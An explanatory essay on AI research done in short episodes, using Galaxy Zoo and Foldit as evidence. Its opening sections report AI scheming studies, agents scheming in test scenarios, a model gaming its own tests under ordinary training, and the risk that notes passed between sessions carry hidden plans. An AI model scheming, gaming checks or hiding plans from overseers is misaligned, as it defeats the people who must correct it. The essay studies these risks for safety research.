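# What crowdsourcing, citizen science and Polymath show about AI research done in short episodes

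## Why short human contributions are a test for short AI episodes

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the work is ordinary research, such as running experiments on models, checking code, reading results and deciding what to try next. AI systems can do a growing share of this work, but they might not be safe themselves. Some researchers propose confining them to short, self-contained episodes. An episode is one bounded run in which an AI system gets a task, works on it, hands over the result and stops, without keeping any memory of its own.

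It is unclear how much research AI can do in short episodes, but people have tried something similar for about two decades. Volunteers have sorted galaxies one picture at a time, paid online workers have written articles one paragraph at a time, programmers have passed half-finished code to strangers, and mathematicians have developed proofs in blog comments. These efforts relied on short contributions, meaning pieces of work that one person finishes in seconds to about an hour and then hands over. Their results are evidence of what people can achieve by combining such contributions.

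### Scheming and long-term goals

The case for short episodes starts from a worry about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training or testing in order to gain power later for its own goals. According to *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023), a model can scheme only if it understands that it is in training and knows what the training rewards, cares about what happens after the episode ends, and concludes that scoring well now will bring more power later to itself or to other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is goal-directed, somewhat better than human, aware of its situation, and trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. Carlsmith describes this number as a gut estimate.

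Training an AI on short episodes might stop it from caring about what happens after each episode. An AI that wants its company to dominate the market in ten years has a reason to behave well until nobody can correct it, whereas power next year is no use to an AI that only wants a good mark for today's bug report.

Carlsmith uses "episode" for the stretch of time over which training pressures a model to care about results. A developer cannot set that stretch just by ending each run early, so stopping runs after an hour does not by itself produce a short-horizon AI, meaning one that training has taught to care only about results within the current episode. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which a simple agent chose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day was nominally a separate episode. One common training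 method taught agents to take the point. Another, called Q-learning, sometimes taught them to give the points away almost nine times in ten, so the pressure from training extended past the end of each day.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the risk grows as training gets longer. Carlsmith points out that even month-long training penalizes a model for giving up reward this month to gain something in the distant future. Still, Carlsmith suspects that practice in long-range planning makes longer-term goals somewhat more likely, and admits that this is partly a hazy intuition. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, speaking personally, Shah expected developers to train over a week or a month at most. Shah thought this would naturally produce a model that grabs whatever reward it can within that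 window, which is far from planning to take over the world. Shah does not rule out that deception learned on short tasks could spread to long ones. Carlsmith also notes that a model seeking reward over a month-long episode would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process, if doing so brought it reward before the episode ended.

There is some experimental evidence linking long-term goals to scheming. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents into 400 invented workplace scenarios, each with a harmless short task, and varied the rest of the instructions. With no long-term goal and no added pressure, four models schemed in about 22 to 32 percent of runs. When the instructions included a long-term goal, the figure rose to between 74 and 81 percent. However, the goals came from a list of power-seeking motives such as self-preservation, so a model that pursued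 one was partly doing as it was told. The models were also old, and the study kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed. The experiment did not test whether short training keeps such goals from forming.

### The billion-dollar example

Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research does not need AIs with long-term goals. An AI can write a paper for people to review, run a brief experiment, look for bugs in a codebase or spend an afternoon attacking a security system without having such goals. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith adds that a whole field can aim at a distant goal without any single AI in it having that goal.

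Carlsmith uses an example to argue that even necessary tasks that are both long and beyond human ability may not require a powerful AI that pursues a distant result. Suppose a person wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The person asks an AI for a plan, carries out the first step, reports what happened and asks for the next step. The AI can find a plan that works, but it optimises only for the reward the person gives for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise a good next step, the AI's best way to earn the reward is to propose one. A year of such steps may earn the person a billion dollars.

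The example works because judging a step is often easier than inventing it, so a person may recognize a good step that they could never have thought of. Carlsmith suggests thinking of the AI as a series of separate agents, each looking only a very short way ahead, rather than as one agent that lasts the year. Mistakes in judging might also be fairly mild. If the AI learns to talk the person into rewarding bad plans, the person gets plans that look good and fail, which is better than getting plans designed for an AI takeover.

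But the person in this story has to tell a good step from one that merely sounds good, and whether a step is good depends on everything around it. Signing a five-year lease, for example, is sensible only if the product sells. So the person also has to keep track of the whole year, remember what failed in March, and notice when thirty reasonable steps are leading nowhere. Carlsmith acknowledges the need to recognise good steps but gives much less attention to keeping track of the whole, which is what we can learn most about from the human projects.

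*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a closely related idea to training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, favours actions that maximise the immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The model maximises r_I + r_A, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward when the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad code could pass them. Under MONA, with exactly the same feedback, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

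That experiment had two steps and used a small model, so it is only a proof of principle. In a second task, about loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's advance judgement with a score from playing the task out to the end, and the cheating came back. The foresight therefore has to come from the overseer. The drawback is that the model will probably never learn a brilliant move whose point no overseer can see, such as the 37th move in a 2016 game of Go, which baffled experts until AlphaGo had won with it.

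People can judge steps in some kinds of research better than in others. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about experimental work, where the next experiment can expose a bad idea. He is less hopeful about conceptual work, such as assessing an argument about a danger that nobody can yet test, because people can only think and argue about it, and their record at that is poor. Anthropic makes a related case for automating the repair of known alignment failures, because public benchmarks can measure success and less depends on human judgement.

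Carlsmith lists four reservations about the short-horizon argument:

- Some of the tasks that safety requires may be too hard for people even to check.
- Developers may lack the control over an AI's goals that they would need to build one that cares only about the short term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term AI into a dangerous long-term one. Carlsmith thinks this worry is correct.
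- Training long-horizon AIs directly may simply work better, and competition would then favour it.

Carlsmith also thought people might well train long-horizon AIs anyway, and they have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access after failures that its existing tests had not caught, then restored limited access with new tests and closer monitoring.

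### What "short" can mean

The word "short" covers three restrictions that often occur separately. A short session limits how long a contributor works at a time. A narrow view limits the contributor's context, meaning what they see or know about the whole project while doing one piece of it. No memory means the contributor brings nothing from one session to the next except what somebody wrote down.

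Short sessions, a narrow view and no memory of earlier work are different limits, and medicine has examples of all three. A family doctor with ten-minute appointments works in short sessions but can read the whole file and remembers the patient from last month. A specialist who sees only the X-ray has a narrow view, however long they look at it. A stand-in doctor who has never met the patient has no memory of the case and must spend time understanding earlier work before adding to it.

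With AI systems, it is especially easy to confuse short sessions with a lack of memory. Nijkamp and Pakhomov (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, report on an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. Sessions ended and the model's working context was repeatedly wiped, but the agent could continue its earlier work because it maintained layers of written summaries, each condensing the layer below. Notes from early in the project changed what the agent did later, with no change to the model itself. Such records help research get done, but they are less clearly good for safety, since a record that can carry findings between sessions could also carry a hidden plan. Ruan and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether covert strategies stay coherent across handoffs and breaks in memory.

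The human projects can test whether short pieces of work produce useful research, though how far the answer applies to AI is a further question. Most of them restricted only the length of a session. A volunteer who contributes ten minutes at a time remembers earlier sessions and can usually read about the whole project between them. The success of such a project therefore doesn't show that an AI under all three restrictions would also succeed, so any comparison has to start with which restrictions the project imposed. The projects also provide no evidence on whether short training prevents scheming, because people keep their own long-term goals however short the task is.

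### The coordinator's five jobs

In the billion-dollar example, one person coordinates all the work. In larger projects, the coordinator is a person or small group that stays with the project and does one or more of five jobs: choosing the question, splitting the work, keeping the record, joining the pieces, and checking and redirecting the work.

A school might raise money by selling a cookbook of parents' recipes. The coordinator chooses the question by deciding that the book will cover quick weekday dinners and leave out cakes, then asks sixty families for one recipe each. Researchers call this second step decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts that people can do separately. The record is a spreadsheet of who has promised what and which recipes someone has tried out. When the recipes arrive, somebody has to convert cups to grams, put the chapters in order and write an index.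 This is integration, or joining finished parts into one coherent result, and it usually takes longer than anyone expected. Halfway through the collection, the coordinator finds eleven lasagnes and no soup, and asks the remaining families for soup.

Each family spent perhaps twenty minutes and didn't need to know what the others were cooking, but none of them could have noticed the lasagne problem.

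The five jobs need not fall to one person, and software can do some of them. A web form, for example, could have counted the lasagnes. For AI safety, it matters most which jobs need someone who stays with the project. Suppose that only a participant who has followed a project for months can redirect it well. Then either a person redirects it, and the research moves no faster than that person can read, or an AI does, and that AI is no longer working in short episodes, so its safety would need a new argument.

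### Why these six cases

The six human efforts range roughly from independent tasks to closely connected ones. This range matters because almost any method can divide work whose parts are unrelated, but the parts of most research are connected. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online pieceworkers could judge a new result in string theory, even if somebody broke the job into many small parts. This is an intuition about what dividing work can achieve, and the more connected projects are the place to look for evidence on it.

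Contributions to Galaxy Zoo were among the most independent, since one volunteer's classification of a galaxy did not depend on anyone else's. In Foldit, a computer game about the shapes of proteins, players could build on each other's solutions, and a program scored the results. Paid online microtasks began with simple jobs and moved on to articles and software, whose parts have to fit together. Contributions depended on each other even more in the relay programming experiments, where each programmer had ten minutes to continue a stranger's code. These experiments grew out of factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard thinking task through small parts that each make sense without the whole. In the Polymath projects, where mathematicians worked on open problems in blog comments, a single remark could change what everyone else should be doing. The Equational Theories Project was also collaborative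 mathematics, but a computer checked the contributions, so a mathematician could use a stranger's proof without having to trust it.

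## Galaxy Zoo: classifying galaxies one image at a time

Galaxy Zoo is a website where volunteers sort pictures of galaxies by shape. It opened in July 2007 and is now the longest-running project on Zooniverse, a platform for research that relies on volunteers.

Astronomers study a galaxy's shape for clues to its past. Spiral galaxies are rotating discs with arms, while ellipticals are smooth, rounded collections of stars. Software could already sort galaxies by colour, since spirals tend to be bluer, but that method misclassifies red spirals and blue ellipticals. The alternative was to look at every picture. The largest set that professionals had sorted by eye held about 50,000 galaxies, while the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which photographed about a quarter of the sky, had produced images of almost 900,000.

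### One galaxy, six buttons

New volunteers read a short tutorial and sorted 15 test galaxies, and those who got more than 11 right could start classifying. The site then showed one randomly chosen galaxy and six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (for example, one seen edge-on), merger, and star or don't know. One click recorded the answer and brought up the next galaxy. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) report that about 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications of 893,212 objects, with an average of 38 per object.

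Classifying a galaxy required no context and no memory of earlier galaxies, though volunteers had both and could also talk on a forum.

To turn the votes into a catalogue, the astronomers threw out every vote from 36 users who had classified the same few galaxies over and over, perhaps with a script. They counted only a volunteer's first vote on any galaxy. A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if at least 80 percent of its votes agreed. The astronomers also tried giving more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, which brought more galaxies up to the threshold but changed almost no labels. About a third of the galaxies entered the clean catalogue.

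Where professionals had classified the same galaxies, the clean catalogue usually agreed with their classifications more than 90 percent of the time. The physicist Michael Longo had sorted about 2,800 spirals by their direction of rotation, and his catalogue disagreed with the volunteers' on 10 of them. When the astronomers rechecked those 10, they found that Longo had misclassified all of them.

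The 80 percent rule didn't suit every question. A later study of colliding galaxies found that any object with at least 40 percent of its votes for "merger" was one. So when Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues released the full data in *Galaxy Zoo 1* (2010), they included the share of votes for every button, which let other astronomers set their own threshold. The Sloan survey added the votes to its official data, as *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) describes.

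### Why voting works, and when it doesn't

Unlike the protein game Foldit, Galaxy Zoo had no program that could score an answer, so it relied on agreement between volunteers instead. Suppose each volunteer is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. A majority vote among five volunteers is then right about 94 percent of the time, because at least three of them have to be wrong about the same galaxy for the vote to fail. With 11 volunteers, the vote is right about 99 percent of the time, and with 39 it would be wrong for about one galaxy in 75,000.

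By the same arithmetic, adding volunteers makes the majority vote less accurate when most people make the same mistake. A distant spiral can look like a smooth blob because the telescope can't pick out its arms. If only 40 percent of volunteers see the arms, a majority vote among 5 volunteers is right 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 11 is right only 25 percent of the time. Lintott and colleagues point out that this error comes from the limits of the images and not from using volunteers.

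They corrected for this bias statistically. They assumed that galaxies of a given size and brightness come in the same mix of shapes at every distance, and took the true mix from nearby galaxies. For example, if a distant group showed twice as many ellipticals per spiral as the matching nearby group, they halved the ratio of elliptical to spiral votes for each galaxy in the distant group. This corrects the totals fairly well, but it doesn't show which individual blurry galaxies are spirals.

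### The mirror test

The question about rotation revealed a subtler shared bias. Longo had reported in 2007 that spirals in the Sloan survey rotate in one direction more often than the other, which would conflict with cosmologists' assumption that the universe has no preferred direction. Galaxy Zoo asked about rotation partly to check this claim on a sample ten times larger. The clean catalogue held 17,100 clockwise spirals and 18,471 anticlockwise ones. If both directions were equally common, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

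Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, tested whether the excess of anticlockwise spirals was real or came from how volunteers classified the images. From late November 2007 the site showed altered copies of 91,303 images, some mirrored and some only converted to black and white. Mirroring turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so a real excess should have reversed in the mirrored images. Volunteers still chose anticlockwise more often, by 6.0 percent of votes to 5.5 on the unmirrored images and 5.9 to 5.6 on the mirrored ones. In a random sample, Land and colleagues counted only spirals that reached 80 percent agreement in both orientations and found 739 of each type.

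The test made volunteers slightly more careful, and they cast about 3 percent fewer votes for spirals while it ran, so the team compared the flipped pictures only with unflipped ones from the same weeks. To correct the catalogue, the team lowered the threshold for clockwise spirals from 80 percent to 78. Land and colleagues called this correction rather crude, and they couldn't tell whether the bias came from human eyesight or from the design of the website.

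Some researchers continued to argue that the excess was real. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, identified its source more precisely. Volunteers disagreed about whether a galaxy had visible arms, but almost never about which way a spiral turned. When the arms were faint, volunteers who saw them were slightly more likely to report them as anticlockwise. The extra anticlockwise votes therefore came from votes that would otherwise have gone to the elliptical and edge-on categories. When Hayes and colleagues used a program with no preference for either direction to choose which galaxies counted as spirals, the excess vanished, even when they kept the volunteers' judgements of direction.

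So nearly every label in the clean catalogue was right, but the total was wrong. Neither checking galaxies one by one nor collecting more votes would have exposed the problem. Somebody had to look at the whole catalogue, find the total suspicious and think of flipping the pictures. An AI system that polls many copies of one model may need this kind of check even more, because the copies could share far more of their errors than 100,000 strangers do.

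### Hanny's Voorwerp and the Green Peas

None of the six buttons let volunteers flag something odd, so they had to report it outside the classification task. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch school teacher, did so after noticing a peculiar cloud beside a spiral galaxy called IC 2497. The cloud became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object". According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), an account of the project, other volunteers had seen the cloud before her, but she was the first to ask about it. The others presumably just classified the galaxy and went on to the next image.

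Van Arkel was fairly new to this, and the site was not yet six months old when a telescope took the first spectrum of the cloud on 8 January 2008. After that, the work needed professionals. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2009), which Van Arkel co-authored, describes observations with several telescopes on the ground and with the Swift satellite, which looked for ultraviolet light and X-rays. The spectra indicated that the cloud was next to the galaxy IC 2497 and that a powerful source had stripped electrons from its gas, but the team found no source bright enough. Lintott and colleagues argued that IC 2497 had contained a quasar, an extremely bright region around a black hole that is swallowing matter, and that the quasar had dimmed within the past 100,000 years while its older light was still reaching the cloud. They also considered a quasar hidden behind dust at an unusual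 angle. *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (Keel, Lintott and colleagues, 2012), which Van Arkel also co-authored, reports a later study of the cloud with the Hubble Space Telescope.

The Green Peas took more persistence from the volunteers. They were small, round, bright green dots, and the survey's software had classified most of them as stars. Volunteers gathered more than 100 of them in a forum thread. In *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*, Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) thank ten of these volunteers by name as the "Peas Corps", including Van Arkel. The site was only about two years old, so none of them can have been involved for longer than that, but at least some were regulars. Land and colleagues (2008) had already thanked another of the ten, Alice Sheppard, for her contributions to the project.

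To turn a thread of odd pictures into a defined class of object, Cardamone and colleagues compared the volunteers' peas with 10,000 ordinary galaxies and 9,500 quasars, and wrote colour rules that separated the peas from both. They applied these rules to the survey's spectra and found 251 objects, all selected in the same way rather than by chance sightings. They could classify 112 from their spectra, and 80 of those were galaxies whose light came mainly from newly forming stars. These galaxies were small and formed stars fast enough to double their stellar mass in hundreds of millions of years, which is quick for a galaxy.

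### A few people did much of the work

The tasks were short, but some volunteers stayed for a long time. In the first Galaxy Zoo, the most common total was about 30 classifications per person, but the average was about 400 because a few people did more than 100,000 each. Classifying 100,000 galaxies takes nearly 140 hours, even at five seconds each.

Other projects were uneven too. Sauermann and Franzoni studied seven projects on Zooniverse in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (2015). Most people who tried a project spent little time on the site and never came back, according to a summary in Physics Today, *Despite low user retention, citizen science efforts cut costs* (2015). Sauermann and Franzoni calculated that paying people for the same work would still have cost a substantial amount, though some projects did much better than others. AI systems don't have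 the problem Sauermann warned of in a Georgia Tech press release, that volunteers might not turn up for subjects that seem dull.

In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) had volunteers label galaxies from the Euclid space telescope, and a small group of keen people again did most of the labeling. One co-author, E. M. Baeten, appears to be the Elisabeth Baeten of the Peas Corps from sixteen years earlier.

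It is unclear how much these regulars' experience mattered. Weighting the votes by how reliable each person seemed barely changed the labels, which suggests experience mattered little for routine sorting. It probably mattered more for noticing oddities, because someone who has seen 10,000 galaxies has a good idea of what a normal one looks like. An AI that starts afresh in each episode would have to get that knowledge from its training or from notes.

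### Machines that predict the vote

Telescopes now photograph galaxies faster than volunteers can classify them. The Euclid space telescope should photograph about 100 million galaxies in enough detail to classify, while all the Galaxy Zoo projects together covered at most 2 million in 15 years. The Galaxy Zoo team therefore uses a program called Zoobot, trained on about 100 million volunteer answers. For a new picture, Zoobot predicts what share of volunteers would give each answer.

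*Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which volunteers classified galaxies with the help of a program, Zoobot. Volunteers first classified 16,671 images without Zoobot, with at least 40 votes each. For the next 30,676, Zoobot removed any image for which it predicted with 90 percent confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see any features. The team retrained it every week on the new votes. Zoobot removed 78 percent of these images early, including 528 that no volunteer saw. The average number of votes per image fell from 40 to 14, and volunteers spent more of their time on complicated galaxies.

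This carried a risk, because Zoobot did not predict answers to the last question, which asked about rare features. One was gravitational lensing, where a galaxy's mass bends light from an object behind it. Near the end of the project, the team took 22,587 images that had not been fully classified and put them on a phone app, where users answered a single yes-or-no question about lenses. The project found 51 new lenses across all its methods.

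Zoobot does nearly all the measuring for Euclid. Walmsley and colleagues collected 2.9 million annotations of 114,000 galaxies from 9,976 volunteers, usually five per galaxy, and Zoobot then measured about 380,000 galaxies. The catalogue took weeks, while earlier ones had taken years. On test images where more than 80 percent of volunteers agreed, Zoobot gave the same answer at least 95 percent of the time for every question. It was weaker on fine detail. Its prediction of the vote for "two spiral arms" was off by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for whether a disc was edge-on. These figures measure agreement with volunteers, so Zoobot would be scored as correct if it repeated a mistake most volunteers made, such as calling a distant spiral smooth.

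Astronomers now use the predicted votes as data, as in *Euclid* (2026), a study of galaxies in clusters. Volunteers have moved towards rarer objects. In September 2026 Roberts (2026), in *Announcing the Overlap Zoo project!*, asked them to check about 4,200 possible pairs of overlapping galaxies. A month later Sanderson (2026), in *Show Off Your Art Skills in Galaxy Zoo*, asked them to find and draw the shells in 1,000 candidate shell galaxies, which form in collisions. Zooniverse reached a billion classifications across all its projects in July, according to NASA (2026), and nearly a third of those projects use machine learning. Burgess and Blickhan (2026), in *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*, found in a survey with over 1,400 responses that volunteers worried most about how machine learning might affect data quality.

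### The science team's jobs

Professional astronomers chose the questions. They asked about rotation because of Longo's claim, then asked about finer features in a second project. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies from that project.

The work was easy to split because each galaxy was already a separate task, but the buttons had to be designed carefully. In some earlier versions, clicking "star or artifact" led straight to the next picture, and a few volunteers seem to have used it to skip through hundreds of galaxies. Pearson and colleagues added a follow-up question after that button and found no more skipping of this kind.

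Software recorded the time, volunteer, galaxy and answer for each click. It also counted the votes, but people had to judge which thresholds and corrections to use when combining them into a catalogue. Volunteers had cast 36 million votes by the end of November 2007, and the full public catalogue came out in July 2010.

The volunteers helped check and redirect the work, since Van Arkel and the Peas Corps pointed to things nobody had asked about. But only the team could follow these up with a telescope, or decide to use the whole site for classifying mirror images. Members of the team also stayed for a long time. Chris Lintott, the lead author in 2008, co-authored both the Pearson and the Walmsley catalogues of 2025.

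## Foldit: protein puzzles with an automatic score

Foldit is an online game in which players reshape a model of a protein and a program scores every shape they try. Researchers at the University of Washington released it in 2008. They were already running protein calculations on volunteers' idle computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein folding. The biochemist David Baker recalls in an interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, that some volunteers wrote in to complain that they could fold the protein better themselves.

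A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, and it generally settles into the shape with the lowest energy. A program called Rosetta estimates this energy, and Foldit's score is the negative of that estimate, so lower energy means a higher score. Finding the lowest-energy shape is hard because even a small protein can bend and twist in about a thousand independent ways.

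Players pull on the chain with a mouse, attach virtual rubber bands, or run automatic tools such as "wiggle", which makes many small adjustments that lower the energy. Most puzzles stay open for about a week. People play alone or in teams, and a leaderboard ranks them.

### Handing on a half-folded protein

Foldit uses an automatic checker, a program that accepts or scores a contribution without human judgement. Galaxy Zoo needed dozens of votes to settle one label, but a Foldit player learns the score of a new shape immediately. This makes it easy to continue someone else's work. A player can load a teammate's model, change it and see whether the score went up, without knowing how the teammate got that far. Little of each contribution is spent understanding earlier work, because the screen shows the whole state of the work.

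The score is much less useful for judging single moves. In 2010 Foldit's developers reported a test on ten proteins whose structures were still unpublished. They compared the players' top-scoring model of each protein with the best model Rosetta's automated method produced from the same starting point. The players came closer to the true structure on five proteins and did about equally well on three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its models were still basically wrong.

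In one of the players' clearest wins, the starting model had two neighbouring strands in the wrong order. To swap them, a player had to pull much of the protein apart, which made the score far worse before it got better. 8 percent of players managed the swap. In about two hours, the top player reached a model typically 1.4 ångströms from the true structure (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The automated method tried some half-swapped shapes but dropped them because they scored poorly, and it never got within 2 ångströms.

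Anyone who rewarded each Foldit move by its immediate effect on the score would have rejected this swap. Approving it took the kind of foresight that MONA requires of its overseer.

### The monkey-virus protease

Foldit's best-known result concerns a protein from a virus that causes AIDS in monkeys. The protein is a protease, an enzyme the virus needs to mature. Researchers had X-ray data from crystals of the protein but could not work out its structure for over a decade. The usual method needs a roughly correct starting model, and none of the available models was close enough.

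In *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game*, Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011) gave players ten rough models and three weeks. Three members of a team called the Contenders made the main advances, each starting from the previous one's model. A player known as spvincent combined parts of several models and corrected much of the overall shape. Grabhorn then improved the packing in the core, and mimi tucked in a loop that had been sticking out. The scientists tested the top-scoring models against the X-ray data, and mimi's stood out as a likely solution. Standard software showed within hours that it was almost certainly right, and the researchers finished the structure a few days later.

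The scientists had learned in CASP9, a 2010 contest in predicting protein structures, that the choice of starting model mattered a great deal. Many of the CASP9 puzzles began from models that Rosetta had already optimised, so almost any change lowered the score, and players made tiny adjustments to shapes that were wrong overall. Khatib and colleagues tried counting only the scores of models that differed enough from the starting model, but players still struggled. For the last puzzle, the scientists rebuilt the doubtful parts of the starting model at random, which gave it a bad score and left room for improvement. A team called the Void Crushers then produced the contest's best-ranked model of that protein. The ten protease models all scored badly at the start, so players could improve them without first having to lower their scores.

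### Recipes as a shared record

In 2009 Foldit began letting players save a series of moves as a "recipe" that others could run, copy and edit. The recipes became a shared record, meaning the notes, code, wiki or database that contributors use to pass on their work. Players could use recipes to share their methods, rather than only the result, as when they shared a protein model.

In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) tracked how players used the recipes over three and a half months in 2010. In that time, 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes almost 159,000 times. The most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, was run 24,273 times. A player called vertex had adapted it from another player's recipe, and many other players later adapted Blue Fuse.

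Blue Fuse weakens the force that keeps atoms apart, so the protein can collapse into a tighter shape. It then restores the force, which pushes overlapping atoms apart, and repeats the cycle, keeping the best-scoring shape. Scientists in Baker's laboratory had independently developed a very similar method, Fast Relax, but had not yet published it. On 6,758 models of 62 proteins, Blue Fuse was more efficient than the laboratory's older published method but less efficient than Fast Relax. When Khatib and colleagues rewrote Fast Relax using only the simpler tools available in the game, Blue Fuse did better in runs of under 200 seconds, and players typically ran it for about two minutes.

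No recipe produced top models on its own. A recipe for fine polishing, for example, is useless on a chain that nobody has folded yet. The top players also ran some recipes at different stages from everyone else. So a newcomer could quickly copy an expert's recipe, but still had to learn when to use it.

### High scores for proteins that would not fold

In later puzzles, players had to invent proteins. Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019), in *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, gave players a straight chain of 60 to 100 amino acids and seven days to choose its shape and its sequence (which amino acid goes where).

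Letting players choose the sequence changed what the score meant. Let E(s, x) be the energy of sequence s in shape x. If s is fixed, the shape with the lowest energy is the best prediction. A designer who wants shape t has to find a sequence s for which E(s, t) is lower than E(s, x) for every other shape x. The game could calculate E(s, t), but checking all the alternatives would have taken far too long. A sequence could get an excellent score in the intended shape even if other shapes had equally low energy.

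Players soon found such sequences. Many of the first top-scoring designs were long spirals, called helices, with no core to hold them in one shape. Others had bulky amino acids that touched many atoms without packing properly, or cores full of tiny amino acids that could shift between several arrangements. Koepnick and colleagues added a rule against each flaw, such as a minimum share of amino acids buried inside the protein. They then made 12 of the new designs in the laboratory, and 6 folded.

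By then every top design was a bundle of three or four helices, because players had worked out that bundles scored best. Koepnick and Haydon, in *Protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), recall that players were bored but had to keep making bundles to stay on the leaderboard. After a new rule allowed at most half of a protein to be helix, players made varied designs that looked as good as experts' work, but only 4 of the 37 that the laboratory tested folded.

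The team announced the first of these tests in February 2015 and then posted no updates for two years. One attempted remedy, a tool that compared designs with a large protein database, made the game very slow, and the team eventually dropped it. Players noticed a discrepancy in the design tools, which led the scientists to discover that Rosetta underestimated the energy of chains bent at strained angles. Professionals had missed this because they usually built their models from fragments of natural proteins, which rarely bend that way. The scientists increased the penalty for strain, restricted players to 19 relaxed types of loop and added new building tools. Of the next 97 designs tested, 46 folded.

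In total, 56 of the 146 designs folded, meaning that the protein was stable, did not clump with copies of itself and had about the expected amounts of helix and other structure. The team worked out the detailed structures of four of them, and all four closely matched the players' models. The 56 covered 20 overall shapes, one of which nobody had seen in nature. It is unclear how much of the improvement from 11 percent to 47 percent came from correcting the score, because the new tools and the loop rule were introduced at the same time.

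The score saved the scientists a lot of judging. Players made more than ten million models, according to the review *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, and about two thirds of the 146 tested in the laboratory were top-ranked designs that nobody had looked at first. Before testing, the team also had volunteers' computers predict how each sequence would fold, and rejected any sequence for which another shape looked as good as the intended one. This check was slower than the game's score and only partly covered the alternative shapes that the score ignored.

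But nobody could have found the score's mistake about strained chains from the score alone. More play would only have produced more high-scoring designs that failed, just as more votes could not have corrected the rotation bias in Galaxy Zoo. Somebody had to test designs outside the game, work out why they failed and change the rules. Players helped work out the reasons, but only the scientists could run the laboratory tests or alter Rosetta. A program that checks formal proofs, like the one in the Equational Theories Project, leaves much less room for this kind of error. Scores for most research are closer to Foldit's, and AI systems exploit them too, as the MONA experiment showed.

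### How short were the contributions?

Foldit only partly fits the model of science done in short contributions. Players could see the whole protein, remembered earlier puzzles, and could work on each puzzle for as many hours as they liked within the week. Some left recipes running overnight.

Experience seems to have mattered more in Foldit than in Galaxy Zoo's routine sorting. Koepnick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between players' rankings in prediction puzzles and in design, which suggests that skill carried over from one to the other. In National Geographic's *Foldit tapping the wisdom of computer gamers to solve tough scientific puzzles*, one player said that experience meant spotting the parts of a structure that "don't look right". Spvincent, who made the first advance on the protease, had also written several of the most heavily used recipes.

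Some players stayed for years. Alexander Boykov and Linda Wei, two of the five players the 2019 study lists individually as authors, also co-authored a 2025 paper on designing drugs in Foldit. So did Alan Coral, Allen Lubow and Bruno Kestemont, who had co-authored *An analysis and evaluation of the WeFold collaborative for protein structure prediction* (Keasar, McGuffin and colleagues, 2018).

Participation was as uneven as in Galaxy Zoo, but 36 players produced the 56 successful designs, and the most prolific made only 10. At least two people worked together on 19 of the 56. Five players cooperated on one design, Foldit1, and 17 times they or their teammates went back to an earlier version and tried another route. These teams show that skilled people can take over each other's half-finished proteins, but not that beginners could have done the same with ten minutes each.

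### After AlphaFold

*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020. Predicting structures was Foldit's original task, but the game has continued, and Foldit announced another puzzle on its news page in April 2026. Players now mostly design molecules and repair published structures.

AlphaFold has become part of Foldit's automatic scoring. In one design puzzle, players could earn 2,000 extra points if AlphaFold confidently predicted that their sequence would take the intended shape. This partly fills the gap in the energy score, because AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. It also gives players a reason to submit sequences that AlphaFold wrongly predicts will take the intended shape.

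The drug-design version of Foldit also had a scoring problem. In *Drugit*, Scott, Smethurst and colleagues (2025) ran ten weekly puzzles in which players designed small molecules to attach to a human protein called VHL. The first puzzle had no penalty for greasy molecules, which tend to make poor drugs, and players produced excessively greasy ones. Chemists saw this in the results and added a penalty, and the greasiness of the next puzzle's molecules was in a better range. They could fix the problem within weeks because greasiness can be calculated from the design, whereas the flaw in the strained proteins appeared only when the laboratory made them.

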